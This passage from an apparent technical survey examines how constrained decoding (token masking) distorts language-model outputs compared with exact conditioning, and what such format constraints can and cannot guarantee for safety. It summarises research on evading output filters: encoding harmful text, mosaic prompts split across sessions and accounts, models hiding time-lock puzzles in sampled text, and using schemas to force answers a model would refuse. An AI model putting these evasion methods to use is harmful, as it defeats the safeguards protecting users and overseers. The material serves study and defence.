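$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*) + \ln\frac{1}{G}.$$

The three-bit example confirms this. All values are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

- The distance from the unconstrained model is the average of $\ln(1/\prod_t Z_t)$, which is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4 ≈ 1.040.
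- The distance from the conditional distribution is ½ ln(3/4) + ½ ln(3/2) ≈ 0.059.
- The logarithm of one over the total permitted probability is ln(8/3) ≈ 0.981.

The last two add up to the first. The 0.981 is unavoidable for any method that enforces the rule, because the same equation holds for every distribution that contains only permitted outputs. The conditional distribution adds nothing to it. Only the remaining 0.059 results from enforcing the rule one step at a time.

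Total variation distance from the unconstrained model does not distinguish masking from conditioning. Both remove all the probability of forbidden outputs and never lower that of a permitted one, so both are at a distance of exactly $1 - G$, which is 5/8 in the example.

### The distance that matters for safety

For a safety argument, the distance from the conditional distribution is more relevant than the distance from the unconstrained model, because the latter also counts the removal of forbidden outputs, which is the purpose of the rule. If a rule blocks a command that the model would otherwise issue 99.9% of the time, the distance from the unconstrained model is at least ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, even if the remaining outputs keep their relative proportions.

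The distance from the conditional distribution reflects changes among the permitted outputs, some of which may be harmful. Suppose an agent must decide what to do with a customer's file, and its schema permits only "delete" and "hold". The unmasked model usually answers "delay", which the designers did not include:

| Answer | Tokens | Model's probability | Conditional probability | Masked probability |
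|---|---|---|---|---|
| delay | `del` `ay` | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| delete | `del` `ete` | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.900 |
| hold | `ho` `ld` | 0.099 | 0.917 | 0.100 |
| other | `ho` and another token | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers come from an example by Lipkin and colleagues, which uses the letters a and b instead of these tokens. The model gives "hold" eleven times the probability of "delete", but the masked agent deletes the file 90% of the time. The mask allows `del` because "delete" is permitted, then removes `ay`, which leaves only "delete". With greedy decoding, the agent would delete the file every time.

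Conditioning also makes deletion more likely, raising it from 0.9% to 8.3%, because the designers left out the model's usual answer. But this increase is predictable. If the unmasked model obeys the rule with probability $G$ and produces harmful but permitted outputs with probability $h$, conditioning raises the probability of harm to $h/G$. Masking can raise it to as much as $h + (1 - G)$, because all the removed probability might go to harmful outputs. Suppose $h$ is one in a million and the unmasked model obeys the rule 99% of the time. The risk stays at about one in a million under conditioning but could be as high as 1% under masking.

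This bound also shows that adding a mask changes little if the model nearly always follows the rule without one, since the probability of any event can change by at most $1 - G$. Developers can also measure the masked distribution directly by testing the system with the mask on, although such tests cannot easily rule out rare failures.

### Why exact conditioning can still give poor outputs

The conditional distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities among permitted outputs, and those may favor bad outputs. Reddy and colleagues prompted a model to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return a JSON record with a single answer field. The correct answer is 14. Under the mask, the model returned 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, to which it gave a probability of 0.46.

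Conditioning would probably not have helped. The opening bracket and the field name are fixed, so masking is exact at those steps. It is also exact at the answer if every candidate answer is equally likely to be followed by the closing quotation mark and bracket. In that case the conditional distribution gives 27 the same probability as masking does. The problem comes from the schema, which makes the model answer immediately, after an opening it would rarely have written and with no room for working. The distance from the unconstrained model can reveal this problem even when the distance from the conditional distribution is zero. Reddy and colleagues therefore let the model write a free draft before it fills in the record.

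Exact conditioning can even produce worse text than masking. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied top-p sampling and top-k sampling, which keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Both methods remove tokens at each step and renormalize, as a mask does. The study compared them with versions that remove the same tokens but rescale the probabilities of whole outputs once. It used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and scored the text by its similarity to human writing, with a maximum score of 1. For the largest model with *p* = 0.9, the text scored 0.51 with renormalization at every step and 0.11 with a single rescaling.

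Gareev and colleagues suggest three reasons, two of which follow from the formula for masked probabilities. Long outputs pass through more steps with a valid mass below 1, so renormalizing at each step raises their probability, while rescaling once favours short outputs. Repetitive loops usually have a valid mass close to 1, so they gain little probability from renormalizing at each step and become less likely relative to more varied text. The third reason is that a language model's most probable text is often dull or incoherent, and rescaling once still favours such text. The result does not show that masking improves outputs under a grammar, because the models were small and the methods remove improbable tokens, whereas a grammar may remove the most probable one.

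The evidence on grammars is mixed. Park and colleagues compared masking with a sampler that gradually approaches the conditional distribution, using Mistral-7B on programming puzzles. Their sampler produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on puzzles about bit operations, but 73% less often on the text-manipulation puzzles that both methods could solve. Results varied widely between puzzles. In 2,000 attempts per puzzle, the sampler produced 1,588 correct programs to masking's 12 on one, and 285 to masking's 1,526 on another. On some puzzles the sampler was still far from the conditional distribution after 2,000 attempts, so not all of its failures are evidence against conditioning. Park and colleagues expect conditioning to help when the model has already learned to solve the task.

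## The case that safety is not a matter of form

Even a decoder that samples exactly from the conditional distribution enforces only a rule about strings. Critics object that most harm depends on what an output means to its reader and what the reader does with it. Whether a string is harmful can depend on its context. A harmful message can take many forms, including coded ones, and outputs that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

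Most of the research behind these arguments is about filters, programs that accept or reject a finished text. The results also apply to masks, because a mask that excluded exactly the harmful texts would also work as a perfect filter.

### The same words in different contexts

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing. Phishing emails and ordinary work emails can both mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A rule strict enough to stop a model from writing phishing emails would therefore have to stop it from writing emails in general. Disinformation raises a similar problem, since someone can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan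 and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the outputs, for instance in email scanners.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A blanket ban is also sometimes justified even though it blocks legitimate requests. A model cannot verify that the person in a requested nude image has consented, so many developers refuse all such requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trade-off. A ban on "deadline" emails would block far more legitimate requests. If one in 1,000 came from a phisher, the ban would block 999 legitimate emails for every phishing email it stopped. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety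 is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a model property, because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it.

Whether an action is safe can depend on context even when nobody intends harm. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, pairs each harmful task with a harmless one. Both tasks follow the same workflow and end in the same irreversible confirmation, but one fact about the item differs. For example, both might involve ordering lunch for a guest with a nut allergy, with nuts in only one of the lunches. A mask that permits the confirmation in one task also permits it in the other, unless the engine has access to the allergy, the ingredients and who the lunch is for.

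Whether advice is safe often depends on who reads it, which the text alone may not show. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared evaluators' safety scores for models' answers when the evaluators had information about the user and when they did not. The scores differed significantly, most of all for highly vulnerable users. Adding the details that users might realistically disclose in their prompts did not close the gap.

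A constraint can still use whatever context the engine has. For example, a refund system could make "approve" an available answer only if the database contains a matching purchase. The argument from context is strongest where the decisive fact, such as the sender's intention, is not in any database.

### One meaning in many encodings

A rule against certain words fails as soon as the model misspells, translates or encrypts them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, turn this observation into a theorem. They distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the string itself, from semantic rules, which concern its content. Masks normally enforce syntactic rules. Besides recalling that no algorithm can decide in general how a program will behave, they prove a limit on semantic rules that holds even for texts of bounded length. It rests on three assumptions:

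- If a text is forbidden, so is every reversible encoding of it that the reader can decode.
- The model can apply any encoding the user asks for.
- The filter does not know which encoding, if any, the user has in mind.

Under these assumptions, a semantic filter must forbid either everything or nothing. Suppose there are four possible texts, A, B, C and D, and only D is harmful. The user and the model may have agreed to swap A and D. A would then convey the content of D, so the filter must forbid A. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

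Under the theorem, a text is forbidden if it could be a coded harmful message, however unlikely that is. The theorem also assumes that the user can decode the message. If the code is a codebook, the user must already have the harmful message in it, and the model's answer reveals only which entry to look up. A cipher works even for texts the user has never seen, but its output looks random and will rarely satisfy a strict rule. If a rule permits 1,000 sentences of 50 characters each, the chance that a random string of that length matches one of them is about 1 in 10<sup>96</sup>. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about short lists of approved outputs. A free-text field, however, accepts encrypted text.

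Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) explain in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that the result also depends on defining harm by what the recipient can decode. If the policy is instead a fixed set of strings and outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden strings form a finite list. A filter that classifies every string correctly then exists in principle, though for some policies no general method can construct it.

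Some harms are almost a matter of form. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop a model from revealing secrets. A program that searched each response for the secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. The search succeeded because the designers knew exactly which strings to look for. A plain search would miss a secret the model had encoded, so the result covers only the kinds of attack the study tried.

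### Filters with limited computing power

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether a filter can recognize harm in a reasonable time. Their proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are encrypted messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open, even for someone with many computers.

Their first theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The adversarial prompts contain a hidden puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. It is realistic to assume that the filter is much faster, because developers want filters to use little compute. The conference version,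 *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), mentions Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have.

The theorem on outputs bears more directly on masks. For every model there is a second model, about as fast, and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Roughly, the second model hides a puzzle in the random choices that normally determine which words come next, so its text has the same statistics as ordinary text. The measure of harm represents the text's long-term effects in the world. In the proof, it depends on the message inside the puzzle, and solving the puzzle takes longer than any efficient filter can run.

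The theorem proves that no efficient filter works for every model and every kind of harm, but it does not show that any existing model hides messages in this way or that familiar harms are hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build for easily recognized harm, and that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way. But they note that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked purely theoretical. They conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model, and the conference version adds that government auditors should have access to models' weights.

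*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) combines filters that have limited computing power with training that makes harmful outputs rarer but leaves them possible. In the experiments, the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters received more computing power but leveled off above zero. A hard constraint reduces the rate to zero only for the outputs its rule excludes.

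### Outputs with a fixed meaning

These results concern programs that have to recognize harm. A hard constraint can avoid that task by permitting only outputs that have a fixed effect in the receiving program. Suppose a refund system accepts only "approve", "deny", "hold" and "escalate". Even if a user and the model have agreed that "hold" is code for something else, the system just puts the refund on hold. The designers can examine all four effects in advance, as with the low-bandwidth oracle's list of safe answers.

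Glukhov and colleagues themselves suggest limiting a model to approved templates. Designers of an email assistant, for example, could approve a set that includes "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]". The model would choose a template, and software would store the contents of the slots separately. Another model could then act on the template without reading text written by a stranger. The designers can check every template, but the guarantee does not cover whatever eventually reads the slots.

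A filter based on such a list can in principle be safe and still rarely block harmless outputs. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs and any small number $\delta$, some finite list covers more than $1-\delta$ of the probability. A filter that passes only the harmless items on that list never passes a harmful output, and it blocks a harmless one with probability below $\delta$. But somebody has to classify every item, and the list may be far too long for that.

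A fixed meaning also leaves the argument from context standing, since the claim behind an approved refund may be dishonest.

### How many bits an output can carry

The reply weakens as the permitted set grows. An output chosen from $N$ possibilities can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a choice from a menu of four options carries at most two. Suppose the designers add a whole-number amount from 0 to 1,023 and a 200-character note. If the note can use any of the 95 printable ASCII characters, each character of the note adds up to $\log_2 95 \approx 6.57$ bits.

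| Permitted output | Number of possibilities | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of four options | 4 | 2 |
| Menu and amount | 4,096 | 12 |
| Menu, amount and 200-character note | about 10<sup>399</sup> | about 1,326 |
| Program of 10,000 characters | about 10<sup>19,777</sup> | about 65,700 |

A reviewer who spent one minute on each combination of option and amount could check all 4,096 in about 68 hours. Nobody can check 10<sup>399</sup> notes, and the note accounts for nearly all of the form's capacity. These figures are upper limits, since ordinary English uses only a fraction of the possible strings. The figure for programs also includes strings that are not valid code, but requiring valid syntax lowers it only slightly, because a comment or a quoted string can hold almost any text.

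The same count indicates where the theorem on output filters applies. The puzzles that Ball and colleagues use contain a product of two large primes and a random number of similar size, which together take about 4,000 bits at a common key length. Such a puzzle fits in a long program but not in the 200-character note.

The number of bits in an output limits how much it can convey, but even one bit can be enough to delete a file. If the model must choose from a short menu, the designers at least know the worst option. They lose that assurance if the model can fill in a free-text field that a person or another model reads. A field that a program only archives does no harm until someone reads it.

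Fixing the meaning of each output is not enough to guarantee safety. When the outputs are full programs, the programming language gives each one an exact meaning, but no general method can determine from the text what every program will do. The designers must therefore also be able to check the meanings they permit.

### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Even short outputs can convey a lot when combined. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts," in which a user requests the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations and then assembles them. If each part also has ordinary uses, a filter can classify every part correctly and still not prevent the harm.

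They also consider the extreme case of a filter that permits only two outputs. Each answer can still reveal one bit of a text that the filter would block, so enough answers reveal the whole text. They conclude that a filter on outputs alone is completely safe only if it permits a single output. With the characters counted above, a 1,000-character text contains up to about 6,570 bits. Conveying that many bits would take 6,570 yes-or-no answers, 3,285 choices from a menu of four, or five 200-character notes. The menu choices would take about eleven months at ten a day.

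This attack requires a user who can ask the model anything, and a model that encodes the same text accurately each time. Approving the inputs as well as the outputs would block it, but the system would then be little more than a lookup table. The provider could in principle check every combination of approved inputs and outputs, but ten successive choices from a menu of four already give 1,048,576 sequences.

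Mosaic prompts also require a user who knows how the parts fit together. A user would already need to know a harmful text to assemble it from single letters. In *Position* (2024), a later version of their paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues add that a tool such as an email program may be unable to combine outputs as a person can. They concede that attackers may not reliably find the undecidable cases, but maintain that attackers could reliably exploit encodings and mosaic prompts.

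An agent can combine harmless pieces without any attacker. *SEAM* defines its harmful tasks by a condition on the user's instruction $I$ and the screens $o_1, \dots, o_n$ that the agent reads:

$$\text{harm}(I) = \text{false}, \quad \text{harm}(o_i) = \text{false for every } i, \quad \text{harm}(I, o_1, \dots, o_n) = \text{true}.$$

In the lunch example, neither the guest's allergy nor the list of ingredients is harmful information by itself.

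Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure accumulation by how much a model's answers increase a user's confidence in a harmful conclusion. Suppose a safeguard limits the expected leakage of each answer to $\varepsilon$. For $k$ questions in separate conversations, they prove that

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + D,$$

where $D$ accounts for dependence between the answers and is zero if, for example, the model's answers are deterministic. Keeping the total below 1 over 100 questions then requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. The safeguard they analyze returns the real answer with probability $\varepsilon$ divided by the worst-case leakage of one answer, and a safe string such as an empty answer otherwise. If the worst case is 0.5, users receive a real answer only 2% of the time, whether or not they mean harm. The formula is an upper bound, so actual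 leakage may grow more slowly.

The paper compares this with privacy research. Removing names from a dataset often failed to protect people, because combinations of other details still identified them. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the published results.

Others try to detect accumulation as it happens. *Magnet* (2026) points out that many safety checks keep no memory between sessions, while users can keep everything they obtain, and proposes monitoring what users accumulate across sessions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes retrieving related questions from other sessions so that a monitor can assess them together. Neither approach helps with questions a user asks another company's model. Glukhov and colleagues warn that attackers can divide a task among several accounts and publicly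 available models.

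## How large the distortion is and what it costs

Calculating the conditional distribution usually takes too much computation, so researchers have measured the gap between it and the masked distribution in only a few cases, mostly with models of about 8 billion parameters. They have more often studied whether models give worse answers when they have to follow a format.

### Small sets of JSON records

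The most precise figures come from Nie and colleagues, who used five sets of JSON records small enough to list in full. They collected the next-token probabilities of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B at every prefix of every permitted record, then used them to calculate both distributions without sampling error.

| Contents of the records | Permitted records | Total variation distance | Effect of masking, relative to the conditional distribution |
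|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 3 | 0.188 | "error" rises from about 8% to 27% |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.421 | type b rises from 1.7% to 43.8% |
| Action and target | 18 | 0.174 | probability shifts across two fields |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.681 | the favourite changes from GET/metrics/v1 to GET/api/v1 |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | one record rises from 1.0% to 12.1% |

The distance does not grow steadily with the number of records, and three records are enough to produce a noticeable gap. A program that reads the status field would get "error" about three times as often as it should. The distance also depends on the wording of the prompt. With three different wordings on the first four sets, it averaged 0.405 and was never below 0.119.

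Each record in this test had exactly one permitted spelling. Ordinary schemas often allow free text and optional spaces, which makes it impossible to list every permitted output, so the figures may not apply to them.

There is also a simple upper limit on the gap. Since neither masking nor conditioning makes any permitted output less likely, the two distributions overlap by at least $G$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(q, p^*) \le 1 - G.$$

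A distance of 0.681 means that without the mask, Qwen3-8B would have written one of the 24 permitted records at most 32% of the time.

### Brackets and budgets

Nie and colleagues report distances of 0.418 and 0.996 for the same grammar of balanced brackets, which permits 988 strings, each with at most 16 characters and three levels of nesting. The lower figure comes from a toy language model, which they used because exact calculations with it take little compute. The higher one comes from Qwen3-8B, using 5,000 samples.

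The toy model often writes balanced strings without constraints, but Qwen3-8B almost never does. In a later exact calculation, Qwen3-8B had about a 1 in 70 million chance of producing a permitted string, and almost all of that probability was on the empty string. Sampling from the conditional distribution therefore almost always gives the empty string. The masked decoder almost always writes some brackets, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.99995. A user who asked for brackets would prefer the masked output, so a large distance does not necessarily mean bad results.

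With the toy model, masking made the strings longer and more deeply nested. They averaged 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 under the conditional distribution.

Rules without nesting can also produce large gaps. Nie and colleagues also calculated the effect of a budget, which limits the number of ones in a string of bits. Suppose each of 24 bits is 1 with probability 0.7 and the budget allows at most eight ones. The masked decoder writes ones at the usual rate until it reaches the limit, then can write only zeros. The conditional distribution spreads the ones over the whole string. The distance between the two distributions is 0.961. A limit on the number of purchases in an agent's plan has the same structure, so a masked agent might use up its purchases too early.

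### Programs and function names

Park and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 36 problems: 15 puzzles about manipulating text, 15 about bit operations and six on parsing English sentences. With each method, they drew 2,000 samples per problem and calculated the KL divergence from the unconstrained model. This is larger than the divergence from the conditional distribution by $\ln(1/G)$, and $G$ was unknown. The results can therefore rank two methods on the same problem, but they don't measure how far masking is from the conditional distribution.

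Their binary-string example is easier to interpret. In it, the share of outputs ending in 1 fell from about 90% to 30%. If Mixtral-8x7B's permitted strings would end in 1 as often as its other strings without the constraint, the total variation distance is at least 0.6.

*AdapTrack* gives a similar case from everyday programming. A code model has to complete a function that computes the rank of a matrix, using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library:

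| Function name | Exists in PyTorch 2.0 | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model is more likely to write the old name, `matrix_rank`, which the library has dropped. The mask allows `matrix_` because other functions start that way, then blocks `rank`. Most of the probability ends up on `matrix_power`, which computes something else. Without the mask, the correct function is 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`, so conditioning would give `matrix_power` at most about 1%. The total variation distance between the masked and conditioned distributions is therefore at least 0.56. The resulting program would be valid code that calls a real function, so checking function names would not catch the mistake.

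### The dispute over accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason significantly worse when they have to answer in formats such as JSON. It compared free answers with answers produced in a JSON mode, answers written under instructions to use a format, and free answers converted to the format in a second step. The converted answers scored about as well as the free ones. Formats sometimes helped with classification, where the paper suggests that limiting the possible answers prevents mistakes. For instance, JSON mode improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis cases.

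In November 2024, .txt, the company that develops Outlines, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, which disputed the evidence against structured generation. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, summarize the company's objection as a complaint that constrained and unconstrained settings were compared unfairly. The company has a commercial interest in the question because it offers structured outputs as a service (.txt, *Your schema is a contract. We enforce it*).

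Later studies also disagree. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a finding by Ray that enforcing a schema reduced accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points, and a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Much of the disagreement comes from treating three changes as one. A developer who switches to structured output usually rewrites the prompt, often leaves the model less room to reason, and turns on a mask.

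### Why a mask alone cannot lower strict accuracy

Strict accuracy is the share of outputs that are both correct and in the required format. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower it if the prompt, the reasoning and the format stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. Masking never makes a permitted output less likely, so the correct answer is at least as likely as before.

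With greedy decoding, the mask changes only outputs that would have broken the format. If the unmasked model's output is already permitted, the mask allows every token in it, and each token is still the most probable one at its step, so the output stays the same.

Nguyen and colleagues tested six Qwen models on joining the last letters of several names. Each model reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer from its reasoning. Constraining the second step's output with masks raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The masks also excluded some impossible answers, so the gain does not come from formatting alone.

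*AdapTrack* reports some exceptions in code generation. StarCoder2 7B solved 56.67% of a set of basic programming problems without a mask, but 52.05% with a mask that enforced typing rules. Since decoding was greedy, an engine that accepted every valid program could not have caused this drop. *AdapTrack* attributes the drop to limitations of the engine, which presumably rejected some correct programs.

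The theorem compares masked answers only with unmasked ones, so masked answers can still be much worse than the model's best permitted answers. *AdapTrack* asked Qwen2.5 Coder 7B for 419 TensorFlow functions whose names had changed. The model gave the correct new name for 7% of them without a mask, 18% with one, and 55% with a method that corrects the distortion.

### The prompt and the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. It tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats. On average, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points even without a mask, and masking lowered it by 1.6 points. The effect was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it was significant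 with the prompt alone.

Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Their schema had one field for the steps of the solution and one for the answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, first in any format and then only in valid records:

| Model size | Free prompt, any format | Schema in prompt, any format | Schema in prompt, valid records only | Schema in prompt and mask |
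|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the mask. But if only valid records count, masking does about as well as the prompt alone, or slightly better.

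The unmasked models often gave a correct answer in a record that broke the schema. The mask made the records valid, but many of the answers in them were wrong. Using the mask loses nothing if the receiving program would have rejected the invalid records anyway, but it loses a great deal if a more tolerant program or a second model could have recovered the correct answers from them.

The scoring method does not fully explain why the two studies disagree, because Lee and colleagues also accepted answers from malformed records. When answering the same kind of mathematics problems in JSON, their six models lost an average of 6.6 points without a mask and 11.0 with one. The mask therefore accounts for about 4 points, compared with about 20 in Reddy and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues used somewhat newer models. They also had a language model judge the mathematical answers, because automatic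 matching missed correct answers written in format markup. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

### Room for reasoning

A schema can also reduce accuracy by making the model answer before it has worked out the problem. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that when a constraint started too early and cut the reasoning short, accuracy fell by more than 30% on grade-school mathematics problems but barely fell on classification. This may explain why Tam and colleagues found losses in reasoning and gains in classification.

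Adding a field for the reasoning does not always solve the problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that the model then has to fit its intermediate results into quoted strings, lists and field names that developers chose for software. It predicts that this will burden models below 3 billion parameters most, and warns that output can match the schema and still contain a wrong answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside a JSON record, though this score varied widely between prompts. It reached 90% when it reasoned freely first and the mask applied only to the answer.

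Lee and colleagues found that separating answering from formatting recovers most of the lost accuracy. A model can write an unconstrained answer and then reformat it, or it can reason before its visible output begins. Many current models already reason first, so their accuracy loss should be smaller than in the older studies.

### Larger and newer models

The loss is smaller or absent in the newer commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested. With masked JSON, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.6 points higher on average than with free answers, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4.3 points higher. GPT-5.4 nano did about as well or better with masked JSON, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points with masked XML. It fell by less than 3 points when the prompt asked for XML without a mask. Lee and colleagues regard this as a fault specific to that model. A developer who tested only the prompt, or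 only JSON, could easily miss such a fault.

These are all small commercial models, and the largest open-weight models in the two 2026 studies that compared masked and unmasked answers most directly have 32 billion parameters. The results suggest that training can remove most of the loss in accuracy, but they do not establish this for the largest models now in use. They also do not measure distortion, because a mask can shift a model's choices between safe and harmful actions without changing how well it answers test questions.

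### When no permitted output is a refusal

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, ask for missing information and admit when they do not know. A constraint can exclude any of these responses. If no permitted output declines the request, the model cannot decline. Sampling more accurately from the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint does not help, because that distribution excludes the same outputs.

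A schema might record a drug dose as a whole number of milligrams. If the patient's weight is missing, the unconstrained model might ask for it 95% of the time and guess a dose otherwise. With the mask, the model always gives a dose. The masked and conditional distributions could agree about which dose, so the distance between them could be zero. The loss appears only in a comparison with the unconstrained model, where the total variation distance is 0.95.

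If the format includes a free-text field, the model can write a refusal there. But it first has to produce an opening bracket and a field name, which it would otherwise rarely put before a refusal. The receiving program might also treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety refusals override the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field of the response, and Anthropic reports it as the reason generation stopped, so software can recognize a refusal without parsing it as data. These exceptions cover only safety refusals, so a developer who wants the model to ask for a missing weight has to include that option in the schema.

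People who run open-weight models have to allow for refusals themselves. They could add the value "cannot answer" to a list of choices, or permit a second kind of record that contains only a reason for declining. They should also describe the option in the prompt. Otherwise the model may put most of its probability on a refusal in ordinary prose, which the mask removes. Whether the output is a dose or "cannot answer" then depends on the remaining probability, which may favour the dose.

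A low valid mass at the first token can mean that the mask is blocking a refusal. However, it was also near zero in Reddy and colleagues' harmless algebra example, because the model would have started its answer in prose. Low valid mass is stronger evidence of a refusal when the prompt already asks for the format, since a model that is going to comply should then begin with a bracket. Whoever writes the constraint can also misuse it to get answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

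### A measurement for current models

A test on current models could use numbers that the decoder already computes. Let $W$ be the product of the valid masses along one masked output. The output's masked probability is $G/W$ times its conditional probability, so averages over masked outputs give

$$G = \mathbb{E}[W], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*) = \ln \mathbb{E}[W] - \mathbb{E}[\ln W], \qquad \mathrm{TV}(q, p^*) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left|1 - \frac{W}{G}\right|.$$

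For the three-bit example, the formulas reproduce the KL divergence of 0.059 and give a total variation distance of 1/6.

The estimate fails if the masked decoder almost never produces the outputs that matter most. With Qwen3-8B and the brackets, the decoder would write the empty string only about once in 19,000 outputs. A sample of 1,000 would probably miss it, making the estimated distance much too small. For schemas with few permitted outputs, such as a choice between tools, researchers should instead calculate both distributions exactly, as Nie and colleagues did.

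The study should use schemas from real agents and the largest current models, with a prompt that describes the format and time to reason beforehand. To isolate the effect of the mask, the researchers would let the model finish each piece of reasoning both with and without it. They would record the distances, how often the model takes the worst permitted action, and how often it declines. For closed models, the provider would probably have to run the test, because it requires the total probability of all allowed tokens at each step.

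A first step that takes less work is to count how often the model produces a permitted output without a mask. If it does so 99.9% of the time, the total variation distance is at most 0.001, and the full test is needed only where an error rate of one in a thousand would be too high.

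## Whether better sampling removes the distortion

Several methods sample from the conditional distribution, exactly or approximately, without changing the model's weights. Exact methods may need many attempts for one output, while faster ones usually remove only part of the distortion. The best choice depends largely on how often the model's unconstrained outputs satisfy the rule.

Two earlier examples are small enough to show what each method achieves. In the three-bit example, the strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3, but masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2. In the file example, the probability that an agent deletes a customer's file should be 8.3%, but masking raises it to 90%.

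### Discarding invalid outputs

Rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely until an output obeys the rule, is exact but takes $1/G$ attempts on average. That is fewer than three for the three-bit example and about nine for the file example.

Real grammars can require far more attempts. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for the SQLite database engine. Only 2 of 500 outputs fitted the paper's grammar, so each valid script would take about 250 attempts. But Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, found that the same model needed only about two attempts to translate each question into a database query.

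A developer can also limit the number of free attempts and apply the mask only if they all fail. After $n$ failed attempts the system falls back on the masked distribution $q$, which happens with probability $(1-G)^n$. The remaining distance from the conditional distribution $p^*$ is therefore

$$(1-G)^n \cdot \mathrm{TV}(q, p^*).$$

If $G$ is 0.32 and masking alone gives a distance of 0.681, allowing up to ten attempts before falling back on the mask reduces the distance to about 0.014 and takes three attempts on average. With the SQLite grammar, where $G$ is about 0.004, ten attempts would reduce the distance by only 4%. If returning nothing is safer than returning a distorted output, the system can stop after the last failed attempt instead of using the mask.

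### Learning from dead ends

Plain rejection sampling can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Park and colleagues designed a sampler called ASAp that remembers where earlier outputs lost probability. It maintains an estimate of future validity for every prefix:

1. Every estimate starts at 1, as masking assumes.
2. The decoder draws an output under the mask, multiplying each allowed token's probability by its estimate before rescaling.
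3. At each prefix of that output, ASAp subtracts the probability of the tokens that the mask removed. It then lowers the estimates of all earlier prefixes to match.
4. The next output uses the new estimates.

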